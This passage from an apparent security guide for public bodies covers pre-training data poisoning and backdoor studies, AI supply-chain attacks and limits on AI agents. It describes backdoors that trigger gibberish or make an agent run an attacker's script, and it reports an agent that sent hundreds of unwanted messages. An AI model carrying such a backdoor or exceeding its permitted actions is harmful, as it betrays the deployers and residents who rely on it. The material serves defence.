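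The researchers tested each model on 300 clean text excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end, and measured the perplexity of its output, or how unpredictable the text was. An increase of more than 50 indicated noticeable damage. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Charts published by Anthropic show an increase of about 240 for the smallest model and final increases above 400 for the others. The same models wrote coherently when the trigger was absent. Attacks with 100 documents failed.

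The poisoned share of the data follows from two figures in the paper. The researchers trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens.

| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned tokens (250 × 1,680) | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 420,000 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 420,000 | 0.00016% |

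The attack still worked when the share of poisoned documents fell by a factor of about 22. If attackers had needed a constant share of 0.0035%, they would have had to plant about 5,400 documents to poison the largest model and more than 300,000 to poison a model trained on 15 trillion tokens. If the required number instead stays near 250, developers cannot protect a model by adding clean data, and collecting more of the web gives attackers more places to plant their documents.

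One plausible explanation is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on clean text doesn't teach the model to respond to the trigger differently. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. The percentage of poisoned data may still matter for other kinds of harm. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), for instance, relates the corrupted share of training data to a model's overall loss of quality on clean text.

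The researchers found a similar pattern in smaller experiments. They resumed training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Phrases that resembled the trigger rarely caused the switch. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

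These results do not show that 250 web pages could take over a current commercial model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the largest model in the study was small by the standards of 2026. The researchers did not test whether the pre-training backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they continued training the German-switching models on clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened. Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen documents into a training set, rather than writing enough of them.

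### Follow-up work in 2026

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a website would end up in training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of nearly 182,000 pages from a public web crawl. They then replaced real comments with poisoned ones in copies of the pages. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the poisoned comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters developers use to remove poor-quality pages. Multiplying the three figures gives an estimate of about 0.13%.

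At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen crawled pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data or, on the same figures, about 6,300 pages if they chose only those with comment sections. Either number is feasible with automated posting. But Graf and colleagues did not post anything on live sites, where moderators and spam filters would remove some comments, and they tested only one openly published set of filters.

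They also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. When poisoned text made up 0.1% of the data, the largest model chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After ordinary fine-tuning, the difference fell to 2.6 points. Smaller models retained more of the bias.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite effect of size when they tested a more dangerous backdoor. They pre-trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with poison making up 0.1% of the data, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server when a file path contained the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on that company's machines. The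 largest agent issued the command in response to 92.7% of test prompts, and the smallest in response to 13.1%. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower.

The 92.7% result required far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues equate 2,500 documents with 0.0005% of their data, so the 0.1% used for that result would be about half a million. When they tried 2,500 documents with a different trigger, a rare string of punctuation, the largest agent issued the command for 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the earlier study. Similar amounts of text therefore reliably caused gibberish in a raw model but had only a weak effect on a finished agent, although the triggers and models also differed.

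The two 2026 studies may have reached different results on model size because they planted different things. Ordinary fine-tuning includes many conversations in which a model weighs options, which may weaken a planted preference, but it probably includes few that mention the trigger. Neither study used models close in size to the leading commercial ones, so a buyer should not assume that a bigger model is safer or more vulnerable.

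Both studies also show why filtering is difficult. Hu and colleagues found that documents stating the malicious rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update, worked much better than fake conversations that demonstrated it. The prose is also harder for a filter to recognise. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes removing triggers by having an LLM rewrite every example before fine-tuning. Rewriting seems to work best against strange text. When Graf and colleagues tested it on pre-training data, it removed the gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims, since a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

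The poisoned agents performed as well as clean ones on normal tasks, so a deployer's acceptance test without the trigger would not have revealed the backdoor. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's actions before they run, through least privilege, lists of permitted commands and human confirmation of risky steps. Deployers can apply these controls without knowing the trigger.

### What signatures and checksums can prove

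The guidance from NSA and its partners is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work. Several of its ten recommended practices are standard security measures, such as encryption, access control and secure deletion. The practices most relevant to poisoning are those for checking where data came from and whether anyone has changed it.

- **Provenance records** show the origin of each item and its path through the system. The agencies recommend a signed log that people can add to but not rewrite, so that nobody can secretly alter the history.
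- **Checksums** are short codes that software calculates from a file. With a suitable cryptographic method, called a hash, even a small change to the file produces a different code.
- **Digital signatures** link a version of the data to whoever signed it. The original supplier signs the first version, and anyone who revises it signs the revision.
- **Trusted storage** keeps the data in a protected environment. Before each training run, the team verifies the database's certificate, and it stops the run if the check fails.

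Suppose a contractor writes 5,000 example replies for fine-tuning System B and includes 100 poisoned ones. The authority receives the file on Monday, calculates its checksum and signs it. On Friday the engineers calculate the checksum again, find that it matches and start training. The match shows that nobody altered the file between Monday and Friday. Neither the checksum nor the signature can reveal the poisoned replies, because they were already in the file when the authority signed it.

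Large public datasets can also be poisoned. Some consist of web addresses rather than the files themselves. In split-view poisoning, an attacker buys an expired domain on the list and replaces its contents. NSA and its partners say this often costs about $1,000 and sometimes as little as $60. A checksum works well against this attack if the dataset's curator recorded one for the original file, because the replacement will not match.

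In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia just before it takes a scheduled snapshot, leaving volunteers no time to reverse the edit. The official checksum therefore matches the poisoned snapshot. The agencies recommend that such sites take snapshots of their pages in a random order or delay publishing them until someone has reviewed recent edits. They also point out that text collected from the open web has no original curated version to compare with.

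A deployer that buys a finished model has even less to check. NSA and its partners suggest asking the developer to certify that its training data contained no known compromised material. This is worth putting in a contract because it makes the developer explain its screening, but a developer could honestly certify a model that has an undiscovered backdoor. Checksums are more useful against malicious model files and software packages, which are a separate supplier problem.

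The agencies recommend adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples when there are few of them, but this advice needs updating. Five months after the guidance appeared, Souly and colleagues published evidence that extra clean data does little to stop a backdoor when the number of poisoned documents stays the same. More data may still dilute random errors or weak biases, but a deployer should not accept the size of a training set as evidence of safety.

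### Telling an attack from drift

Data drift occurs when the data a model receives in use gradually becomes different from the data it learned from. It affected Zillow's pricing model when the housing market changed. NSA and its partners recommend monitoring a model's inputs, outputs and accuracy. Their rule of thumb is that a slow decline is probably drift, while an abrupt and dramatic change is more likely to be an attack.

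The rule is a reasonable way to decide which alarm to investigate first. If an electricity forecast is suddenly wrong across a whole district, staff should check for tampering with the input data as well as harmless causes, such as a sensor that now reports in different units. But an employee who changes consumption figures a little each week could cause a decline in accuracy that looks like drift, and a backdoor may not affect average accuracy at all until the attacker uses it. The operator can make slow tampering easier to find by comparing a sample of the model's input with an independent record, such as readings taken directly from meters.

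### Has anyone poisoned a public service?

Members of the public deliberately corrupted Tay, a live service, but a company ran it as an experiment and nobody depended on it. The research since then includes no confirmed poisoning of a service run by a public body. Souly and colleagues, Graf and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues all attacked models in their own experiments. NSA and its partners call split-view and frontrunning poisoning viable threats, but they cite research on feasibility and cost rather than a named victim. The Irish case of falsified electricity data was hypothetical.

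A lack of reported poisoning attacks is weak evidence that they are rare. A council could run a backdoored model for years without encountering the input that triggers it, and a false document in an index may look like an editor's mistake. A risk register should therefore give the likelihood of a poisoned commercial model as a wide range and note that no reliable figure exists. Protecting documents and memory is easier to justify, because edit controls and source records also catch the honest errors that every public body already has.

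## Checking models, software and suppliers

The AI supply chain includes models, software, hardware, infrastructure and outside services, as well as training data. A deployer can check some things itself, such as the format of a model file or the version of a software package. For others it relies on the supplier's assurances, so the contract matters. The best-documented attacks have come through ordinary software used with models, which a competent IT team already knows how to check.

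### Six parts of the supply chain

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) and seven partner agencies divide the AI supply chain into six parts. The table gives one failure and one check for each.

| Part | A possible failure | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Outside training data contains errors or planted text | Scan it on an isolated machine before it enters internal systems |
| Models | A downloaded model file runs malicious code when an engineer opens it | Accept only file formats that cannot hold executable code |
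| Software | A programmer installs a malicious package whose name resembles a real one | Allow only approved packages, in approved versions |
| Infrastructure | An intruder on a public AI server reaches the administrators' controls | Put those controls on a separate network with its own sign-in and audit log |
| Hardware | An AI chip's driver or firmware contains malicious code | Allow only signed drivers and firmware |
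| Outside services | A breach at a provider exposes its customers' data | Review the provider's security record and put its duties in the contract |

The agencies say most infrastructure and hardware risks are the same as in conventional systems, so a council can leave those two rows to its existing IT team. The agencies do not rank the six parts, but a council that rents a finished chatbot should spend most of its time on the last row. A council that downloads and runs a model has to deal with all six.

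The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) published the first version of the guidance alone on 16 October 2025. On 5 March 2026, it released a revised version with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* dates the American copy 13 March, and NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) dates the New Zealand copy 6 March. The Australian Signals Directorate's summary of the revisions, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists new sections on quarantining data and testing a model's performance.

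The revision also dropped some statistics. The October text said that around 25% of organisations had been victims of AI data poisoning and around 65% had suffered an AI-related data leak. The March text replaces these figures with "several" and "the majority", so a security officer should not quote the old percentages in a business case.

### How a model file can run code

Developers save a trained model in a file so that other people can load it, a process called serialisation. Many older model files use pickle, a format built into the programming language Python. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and the format allows an instruction that tells Python to find a function and call it.

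An attacker can add an instruction to a model file that calls a function for running system commands. When an engineer loads the file, Python follows its instructions and runs the attacker's command with the engineer's permissions, before anyone has asked the model a question. The model may then work normally, giving the engineer no reason to suspect anything.

Safer formats store only data. A safetensors file, for example, contains a short description of each block of numbers and its position, then the numbers themselves. The loading software copies the numbers into memory without having to call any function named in the file. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that such formats rarely have significant disadvantages, so a deployer can reasonably insist on one. If a model exists only as a pickle file, the deployer can load it with a "weights-only" setting, which blocks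 most functions.

Even when a model's weights file is safe, other files supplied with it may not be. Attackers can put malicious code in an installation script or in the program that prepares text for the model. An engineer who downloads a safetensors file and then agrees to run the publisher's accompanying Python code is again at risk of running malicious code.

A safer file format also does not reveal a backdoor left by poisoned training. Suppose the fictional authority has two copies of a model for System B, its email assistant. One is clean, and the other discloses confidential records when an email contains a certain phrase. Both files hold billions of numbers in the same arrangement, load safely, and would pass a scanner that looks for executable code. They differ only in the values of those numbers, which an engineer cannot read as a set of rules.

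Attackers can also hide pieces of ordinary malware among a model's parameters, where antivirus software may not scan. The pieces do nothing until another program reassembles and runs them. Fine-tuning the model or removing some of its parameters can break them up, but often makes the model perform somewhat worse. Either method also changes the file, so it will no longer match the publisher's checksum and the authority would need to record a new one.

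### What signatures and bills of materials prove

A digital signature on a model file is useful when an engineer downloads the model from a website other than the developer's. As with training data, the signature cannot reveal a problem that existed before signing, so a developer could unknowingly train a backdoored model and sign it. Someone who stole the developer's key could also produce a valid signature.

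A checksum on the download page gives limited assurance that a file is genuine, because an attacker who can replace the file can often replace the checksum too. The authority should get the expected checksum from a separate source, or verify a signature with a key it already trusts. The agencies also recommend a registry of model versions that staff have verified, tested and approved. If the authority's software loads only files in the registry, engineers cannot skip the check when they are busy.

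Customers of a hosted model have no file to check, so they have only the provider's statement about which version produced an answer.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a program and their versions. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) does the same for an AI system and should include the sources of its training data and its known limitations. These lists are most useful when a new vulnerability becomes public. If System C, the refund agent, contains a flawed package, the authority can find it by searching the list instead of waiting for its supplier to reply.

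A bill of materials is the supplier's own account, so it may omit components, and it doesn't show whether the listed ones are safe. If an AI bill of materials lists "public web pages" as training data, the buyer learns that strangers could have contributed poisoned text but can't tell from the list whether anyone did.

The March 2026 guidance tells organisations to require an AIBOM or equivalent document, but a passage kept from the October version describes purpose-built AIBOMs as still emerging, so buyers should expect the documents to vary a good deal between suppliers. Buyers can require each document to include at least the model's name, version and developer, any earlier model it builds on, the types of training data used, its software components and its known limitations.

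Reproducible builds provide stronger evidence. The developer publishes the components with instructions, and the user builds the finished product and compares checksums. This can work for ordinary software and perhaps for a small model, but a council could not afford to retrain a large language model to check that the result matched.

### Malicious packages aimed at programmers

In 2025, attackers published malicious packages on npm and PyPI, public libraries of ready-made JavaScript and Python code. According to NCSC-IE, researchers attributed the campaign to the Lazarus Group, which Western governments link to North Korea. The attackers posed as recruiters and set job applicants a coding task that involved installing one of the packages. An applicant who did the task on a work laptop could give the attackers a route into the employer's development systems. npm and PyPI removed the packages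 after researchers reported them.

NCSC-IE bases its account on press coverage and does not give the number of victims or say that the attackers singled out AI projects. The case is relevant because AI systems depend on many packages from the same two libraries, and the programmers who install them often hold powerful credentials.

A list of approved packages would probably have blocked these, since few organisations would have had a reason to approve them. It might not have helped with another case in the joint guidance. In 2024, attackers compromised a genuine AI library, and people who installed the compromised release also installed cryptocurrency-mining malware. An organisation that had approved the library by name would have let that release in. To keep it out, it would have had to approve a specific earlier version and wait before accepting the new one.

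Delaying updates is also risky, because a new release may fix a flaw that attackers are already using. A sensible compromise is to hold routine updates for a few days but test and install urgent security fixes at once, starting with internet-facing software.

### Flaws in Ray and Langflow

Ray is open-source software that spreads AI work across many computers. In 2024, attackers exploited vulnerabilities in it to run their own code and steal data from AI computing clusters. The March 2024 Forbes article that NCSC-IE cites reported hundreds of breached servers. Control of the servers gave the attackers access to whatever was running there, so they did not have to mislead a model.

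The public record is more detailed for Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents and RAG systems by connecting components on a screen. Attackers have exploited at least three separate flaws in it, each listed in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

| Flaw | Became public | First reported sign of exploitation | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | April 2025 | 5 May 2025, when CISA listed it as exploited | Version 1.3.0 |
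| CVE-2025-34291 | December 2025 | 23 January 2026 | Updates released in December 2025 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | 17 March 2026 | 18 March 2026 | Version 1.9.0 |

The Irish risk assessment describes a Langflow vulnerability from January 2025 that exposed thousands of installations, but none of the three flaws fits that date. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-3248 Detail* (2025) dates the earliest entry to 7 April 2025. NCSC-IE's reference gives CVE-2026-33017, which is the flaw of March 2026. The month may come from the second flaw, since CrowdSec's *CVE-2025-34291 Exploited in the Wild* (2026) reports attacks on it from 23 January 2026, but this is a guess. The CVE number is a safer guide to which flaw the assessment means.

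A team that relies on the mistaken Irish date may assume that its 2025 updates fixed the problem. As Help Net Security's *RCE flaw in tool for building AI agents exploited by attackers (CVE-2025-3248)* (2025) explains, the first flaw let anyone submit code to a part of Langflow that did not require a login. The developers added a login there. NVD's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) describes a different entry point, which was public by design so that visitors could run published workflows. It was meant to load these workflows from Langflow's database, but it also accepted workflows supplied by visitors, and the server ran any Python code in them without restrictions.

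A single web request was therefore enough to take over the server. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) describes attacks on deliberately vulnerable copies of Langflow that the security company put online to observe attackers. The first attempt came about 20 hours after the public warning, although nobody had published a working exploit. About five hours later, an intruder began to collect secrets from one of the servers. On a real installation, these typically include database passwords and keys to cloud and AI services.

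Sysdig saw attacks on its decoys from six internet addresses in 48 hours. Four sent identical code and the other two sent stolen data to the same server, so there may have been only two attackers. Attacks on decoys cannot show how many real organisations lost data. Sysdig also sells intrusion detection software and recommends intrusion detection as the primary defence when patching is too slow. The timing is still a serious warning, because Sysdig estimates that organisations typically take about 20 days to install a patch, 24 times as long as these attackers took to attack.

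Waiting for an official alert would not have been fast enough either. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities eight days after the warning and set a deadline of 8 April, 22 days after the warning. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026), which covers the second flaw, is dated 29 May, four months after the first attacks CrowdSec observed. An authority that uses Langflow should follow the developers' own security notices. It should also put the tool behind a firewall or a separate login, which would have stopped anonymous attackers from reaching the March flaw even before the patch.

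NCSC-IE's invented scenario about refund agents depended on a flaw in this kind of software. The Langflow case shows that attackers look for such flaws in practice, but it does not make the scenario's large fraudulent payments any more certain.

### Malicious models and connectors

Attacks through shared models are less well documented publicly. The joint guidance cites research from 2025 in which malicious model files got past the security checks on popular sharing platforms. It doesn't name the platforms or any victims, so the case shows that the checks are unreliable but not how often people are harmed. Deployers should scan downloaded models but should not treat a clean scan as proof of safety. The guidance cautions that it can be hard to verify how well the new scanning tools work.

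A connector, the software that links an agent to a mailbox, database or other tool, could be similarly malicious. It might deliver every message correctly but also send a copy to an outsider. The user would not notice, and testing the model would not reveal the problem because the model would be working properly. The authority should review a connector like any other program that handles confidential data, keep it on a fixed version and give it an access key that works only for the records it needs.

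The March 2026 Langflow attacks are stronger evidence of this danger than the unnamed malicious models, even though the attackers did not plant a connector. They wanted the keys that connect an agent to its tools. With those keys, an attacker could open the databases directly, regardless of the limits the authority had placed on the agent.

### Questions for a supplier

The Law Society of Ireland's *Strengthen procurement rules* reports on a national assessment that warned of opaque, concentrated technology supply chains and dependence on single vendors. The assessment called for checks on a supplier's security and on the laws it operates under. The warning covers IT in general, but AI services often add another company to the chain. For System C, the authority has a contract with a software firm, which has another with the company that runs the model.

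NCSC-IE wants public bodies to set security requirements before they choose a supplier. These questions combine its advice with the joint guidance:

- Which company developed the model, and which other firms will handle our data?
- Where will the data go, how long will each firm keep it, and will anyone use it for training?
- How do you check model files and software packages before you install them?
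- How quickly do you fix serious vulnerabilities, and can you show us your records?
- Can we see your bill of materials and your latest independent audit?

A supplier may answer the third question with a certificate for ISO 27001, a general standard for managing information security. The certificate is useful evidence that auditors examined the company's security management, but it doesn't show that they checked the model for a backdoor. Buyers should also check that the certificate covers the service they intend to buy.

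### Contract terms

The Irish and joint guidance tell buyers to agree on incident notice, limits on data use and each party's responsibilities, but leave the details to them. The time limits below are examples that the fictional authority might propose.

| Subject | Term to request | What the authority can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model changes | 30 days' notice, with the old version available meanwhile | Run the same test cases on both versions |
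| Logs | A record of prompts, outputs and tool calls that the authority can export | Perform an action and find it in the log |
| Breaches | Notice within 24 hours of discovery, including breaches at subcontractors | Very little until a breach happens |
| Use of data | No training on the authority's data without written permission | Inspect the settings, but trust the supplier for the rest |
| Exit | Export in a usable format, then written confirmation of deletion | Try an export during the trial; deletion is much harder to verify |

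Including subcontractors in the breach term matters for System C because delays in giving notice can add up. If the model company has 72 hours to tell the software firm, and the firm has another 72 hours to tell the authority, six days could pass before the authority knows to change its passwords. The authority can ask the software firm to obtain faster notice from the model company. It can also request a named contact at each company and an agreed plan for handling incidents together.

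The term on model changes needs an exception for emergencies, because a supplier should not have to wait 30 days to fix a dangerous fault. The authority could then accept immediate notice and retest as soon as possible. The exit term has to cover prompts, search indexes and any fine-tuned model as well as the original documents. Otherwise, the authority may recover its files but lose the work that made the system useful. The contract should also cover service continuity, although it cannot guarantee that the service will keep running if the supplier fails.

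### How much a small body can do

A town council will rarely persuade a global cloud company to change its standard terms. NCSC-IE's example of a 500-person department with a writing assistant reflects this. The department checks the vendor's published commitments on data and incidents and relies on the existing terms for deletion, without negotiating changes or inspecting the vendor's systems.

Half of the 12 respondents to the Irish survey appear to have been very concerned about supply chain risk from AI vendors. Respondents also asked the agency for help with buying AI and for a list of approved tools. Both would suit small bodies, since hundreds of councils would otherwise have to read the same audit reports, often without a specialist to interpret them.

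A small council still has some power over a supplier because it decides what to connect. If the supplier will not report breaches promptly, the council can use the product for public documents and keep housing records out of it. If the supplier will not announce model changes, the council can run a fixed set of test questions every week and investigate when the answers change. It should keep the reference answers somewhere the supplier cannot edit them. These measures are weaker than a good contract but do not require the supplier's agreement.

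The council should record which claims it has checked and which it has accepted on trust. Unless someone has evidence of deletion, the risk register should say "The supplier says it deletes prompts after 30 days" rather than "Prompts are deleted after 30 days". The person who accepts the residual risk can then see how much of it depends on unverified assurances.

### Running a model locally or renting one

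An organisation can avoid some of this dependence by running an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published for download. In NCSC-IE's second worked example, a large department runs such a model on a private cloud to keep control of citizens' questions and build its own expertise. The department chooses the model based partly on its licence, origin, maintenance record and security notices, and records in advance what would make it switch to another.

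The department can inspect a model more thoroughly if it hosts the model locally. It can verify the model file's signature, scan the file, test the model without an internet connection and keep an exact copy for later investigation. A customer of a provider's service can usually test only the model's behaviour. But having the weights is not enough to tell whether a model contains a backdoor.

Having a copy of a model doesn't remove its biases either. NCSC-IE cites 2025 research that found more propaganda and anti-Western bias in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, than in models from democratic countries. The study's title names only one American model for comparison, OpenAI's o3-mini-high, so the study is weak evidence about Chinese models in general. Its finding is still a good reason to test any model on politically sensitive work, wherever it runs.

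Patching is usually easier with a provider's service, because the provider's engineers can update the servers for every customer at once. A department that runs its own model has to watch for flaws in the operating system, the software that serves the model, and tools such as Ray or Langflow, and it may have less than a day to respond. Some flaws in the model itself can't be fixed with an ordinary patch. The developer may release a better version, but the department must then test and install what is effectively a new model. If the developer abandons the project, the department has to find a replacement.

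Local hosting gives the department more control. It decides when to change versions, where prompts are stored and who can see them, and no provider can withdraw the department's copy of the model. However, the department also has to pay for computing power and keep enough skilled people to run the service, including at weekends. In the Irish example, the department assigns a dedicated engineering team and hires a specialist partner, so it still depends on an outside supplier.

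A provider's service is probably safer for most small councils, which are more likely to miss an urgent patch than to find a flaw the provider's engineers overlooked. Local hosting makes more sense for a body with its own engineers and data that must not leave its premises, or for a utility that needs a model to work without an internet connection. A compromise is to have a cloud company run a chosen open-weight model in a private environment. The contract should state who patches each layer, from the operating system to the connectors, because each party may otherwise assume the other is doing it.

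## Setting limits on AI agents

The deployer decides what an AI agent may do, even if another company patches the software. An agent can make a payment or delete a record before anyone reads its output, so the deployer has to set limits in advance, in code the agent cannot change. These limits have to work both when an attacker takes control of the agent and when the agent exceeds its task without an attacker's involvement.

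The fullest official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with CISA, NSA and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. System C, the fictional authority's refund agent, approves payments and reads bank details, so using it goes against that advice, though most of the recommended controls would still suit it. The agencies illustrate their advice with invented scenarios and don't measure how well the controls work, so the case for each control depends on their reasoning.

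### Five classes of risk

| Class | What can go wrong | Scenario in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs, or someone steals its credentials | An attacker uses a procurement agent to change contracts and approve payments |
| Design and configuration | Unvetted components, outdated permissions or weak separation open a route between systems | An attacker moves from a support-ticket agent to agents that handle billing and refunds |
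| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or someone persuades it to do harm | An insider asks a patching agent to delete the firewall logs as well |
| Structure | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | Agents hand tasks back and forth until computing resources run short, then accept each other's invented results |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action | Several agents jointly produce a wrong payment, and their logs do not explain it |

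The classes overlap. The agencies put the patching agent under behaviour, but it could delete the logs only because the organisation had given it write access to the whole file system. A team that saw this only as bad behaviour might spend weeks rewording the agent's instructions when it could remove the access instead.

The design scenario is the closest to System C. An organisation connects an outside scheduling component to its support agent and grants broad access at start-up. The agent stores that permission and still relies on it after an attacker compromises the component. Weak separation between agents then lets the attacker reach the neighbouring refund agents. Even if System C is well configured, its organisation could therefore lose money through another department's agent.

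Some structural risks have no close equivalent in an ordinary IT risk register. For example, an agent often picks a tool by its written description, and the agencies warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. They recommend a standard, neutral format for these descriptions. Accountability is difficult partly because an agent can act differently on identical prompts, so an investigator who reruns a request may not see the original mistake.

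### Breaking the procurement attack

In the privilege scenario, an organisation lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. The agencies list their controls elsewhere in the document, but most match a particular step of the attack.

| Step | Control that would break it |
|---|---|
| The organisation gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts | Narrow permissions: the agent can read contracts but not edit them, and can approve only purchases that match an order |
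| It reviews the permissions only at launch | A check against current rules at every call, with regular audits |
| Other agents begin to trust the procurement agent's output | Each agent verifies who sent a message and checks important facts against another source |
| An attacker compromises a minor tool and gains the agent's access | The tool runs in isolation, with its own identity and a credential for its one job |
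| The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alarm | A person approves contract changes and large payments; software pauses the agent when its activity looks unusual |
| The logs show a trusted agent apparently doing its work, which delays detection | Each log entry records who made the request and who delegated the authority |

The controls in the first two rows depend on each other. Suppose the organisation checks every call, but its only rule is that the procurement agent may approve payments. An attacker who tricks the agent into making requests (a "confused deputy" attack) will pass every check, because the requests come from the right agent with valid credentials. Checking the agent's identity more often will not help. The rule also has to cover the supplier, the amount and the matching order.

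### Identity, credentials and permission checks

If System C shared a service account with two other agents, the authority could not tell from the payment log which of the three had approved a refund. It also could not cut off one without stopping the others. The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity and keys, and to be listed in a trusted registry. Systems should refuse any agent that is not listed. Staff should also compare the registry with the agents that are running, because some agents can create others to handle parts of a task.

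Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do. When System C opens a claim, an identity service could issue a credential that works only for that claim and expires after ten minutes. It would be of little use to an intruder like those who collected keys from Langflow servers. However, an attacker who controls the agent while it works can use each new credential as it arrives.

The agencies recommend a central service that decides whether to permit each request. System C would send the service its identity, the claim number and the proposed refund, and the service would apply the rules in force at that moment. If the head of revenues suspended refunds at 10:15, a request at 10:16 would fail. Every agent would depend on the central service. If it breaks down, they should all stop, and staff will have to approve refunds by hand.

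Isolation means System C can reach the claims database and the payment system but not the housing agent or the open internet. The agencies say agents should not be able to write to logs or change their own privileges. The authority should also prevent System C from changing the fraud rules, since that ability was the weakness in NCSC-IE's refund scenario.

A useful log entry would show that System C approved a €180 refund on a named resident's claim, which credential it used, and that it acted under a rule set by the head of revenues. If another agent passed on the claim, the entry should record that too. The agencies concede that agents produce long, repetitive logs that are hard to extract anything meaningful from. They suggest comparing an agent's own reports with independent system logs. For System C, software could match the agent's approvals to the bank's payment list every night and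 alert an officer to any payment that appears in only one of them.

### When approval becomes a formality

The agencies want a person to approve actions that have a large impact or are hard to reverse, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that made this decision could exempt itself. If an agent asks to delete a log, a person should review the request first.

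For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest requiring approval from several agents. This offers less protection than it seems to, because two agents that use the same model are not independent, and one planted sentence could mislead both. A second check on System C would be more reliable if ordinary code compared the claim with the payment record.

Human approval can also fail when there are too many requests to check. Suppose System C receives 120 claims a day and an officer needs six minutes to check one properly. Reviewing them all would take 12 hours. An officer with six hours available has three minutes for each claim, so either the queue grows or the officer starts approving claims based on the agent's summary. Most claims are genuine, so this will seem to work until a false one arrives. The log will list a human approval for every payment, whether or not the officer checked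 the claim properly.

The agencies warn that agents can act faster than people can monitor them, but they don't say how many requests one reviewer can handle. The authority can find out by adding a few known false claims to the queue, with payment disabled, and counting how many the officer catches. It should also make claims wait when the queue is full. If the software approved them automatically, an attacker could submit hundreds of small claims to get a false one approved.

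A threshold makes the work manageable. If 30 of the 120 claims exceed €250, the officer can check those in three hours and have time left for claims with newly changed bank details, which a person should also approve.

### A loss limit for System C

The authority now has to decide how much the agent can pay out without a person involved. Suppose the 90 smaller claims usually total about €6,300 a day, and the busiest day last year reached €9,200. The authority sets limits of €250 per payment and €10,000 per day. These figures are invented, like the rest of the example.

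The limit on each payment does little by itself. A hijacked agent that approved one €250 refund every second would pay out €21.6 million in 24 hours. The daily limit stops it after 40 such payments, but the largest loss also depends on when a person next looks:

*largest loss = daily limit × number of daily allowances available before a person must act*

| Arrangement | Allowances | Largest loss |
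|---|---|---|
| Limit resets at midnight; an officer checks at 9am on Tuesday and again on Wednesday | 2 | €20,000 |
| Limit resets at midnight; the checks are on Friday and Monday | 4 | €40,000 |
| Limit resets at midnight; the office closes from Friday to Monday for a holiday | 6 | €60,000 |
| An officer must release each new allowance | 1 | €10,000 |

On an ordinary weekend, an attack that starts just after Friday's check can use four daily allowances, from Friday's to Monday's, before the officer arrives on Monday. The authority can avoid this by replacing the midnight reset with a manual release. Some genuine refunds would then wait until Monday if the agent used up its allowance on Saturday, but this delay seems reasonable because the change cuts the largest loss to a quarter.

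The calculation holds only if the limit works as intended. If ten copies of the agent run at once, each might read a remaining balance of €250 and spend it, taking the total to €12,250. The payment system can prevent this by reserving each refund against a single shared counter before approving it. The counter also has to be outside the software that runs the agents, or an intruder who takes over that software could raise the limit.

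The manual release reduces the worst-case loss from automatic refunds to €10,000, down from the €2 million in the authority's risk register, and lowers the impact score from 5 to 3. At the assumed 0.5% yearly chance of an attack, the expected loss falls from €10,000 a year to €50.

The limit does not prevent small, repeated overpayments or data theft. If System C overpaid each of the 90 small refunds by €20, it would lose €1,800 a day without reaching €10,000. Over 250 working days that comes to €450,000, so the officer who releases the allowance should also check a sample of past refunds in detail. An attacker could also copy every claimant's bank details without making a payment, so the agent's credential should open only one claim at a time.

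Similar caps are useful for anything an agent can do repeatedly. Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reported that Chris Boyd, an American software engineer, gave the open-source agent OpenClaw access to his messages. He said it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also wrote to random contacts. A cap of ten messages an hour would have made this only a nuisance. Willison (2026) called for hard budget caps by default on "pretty much everything" in the title of an October post.

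### The gym waiting list

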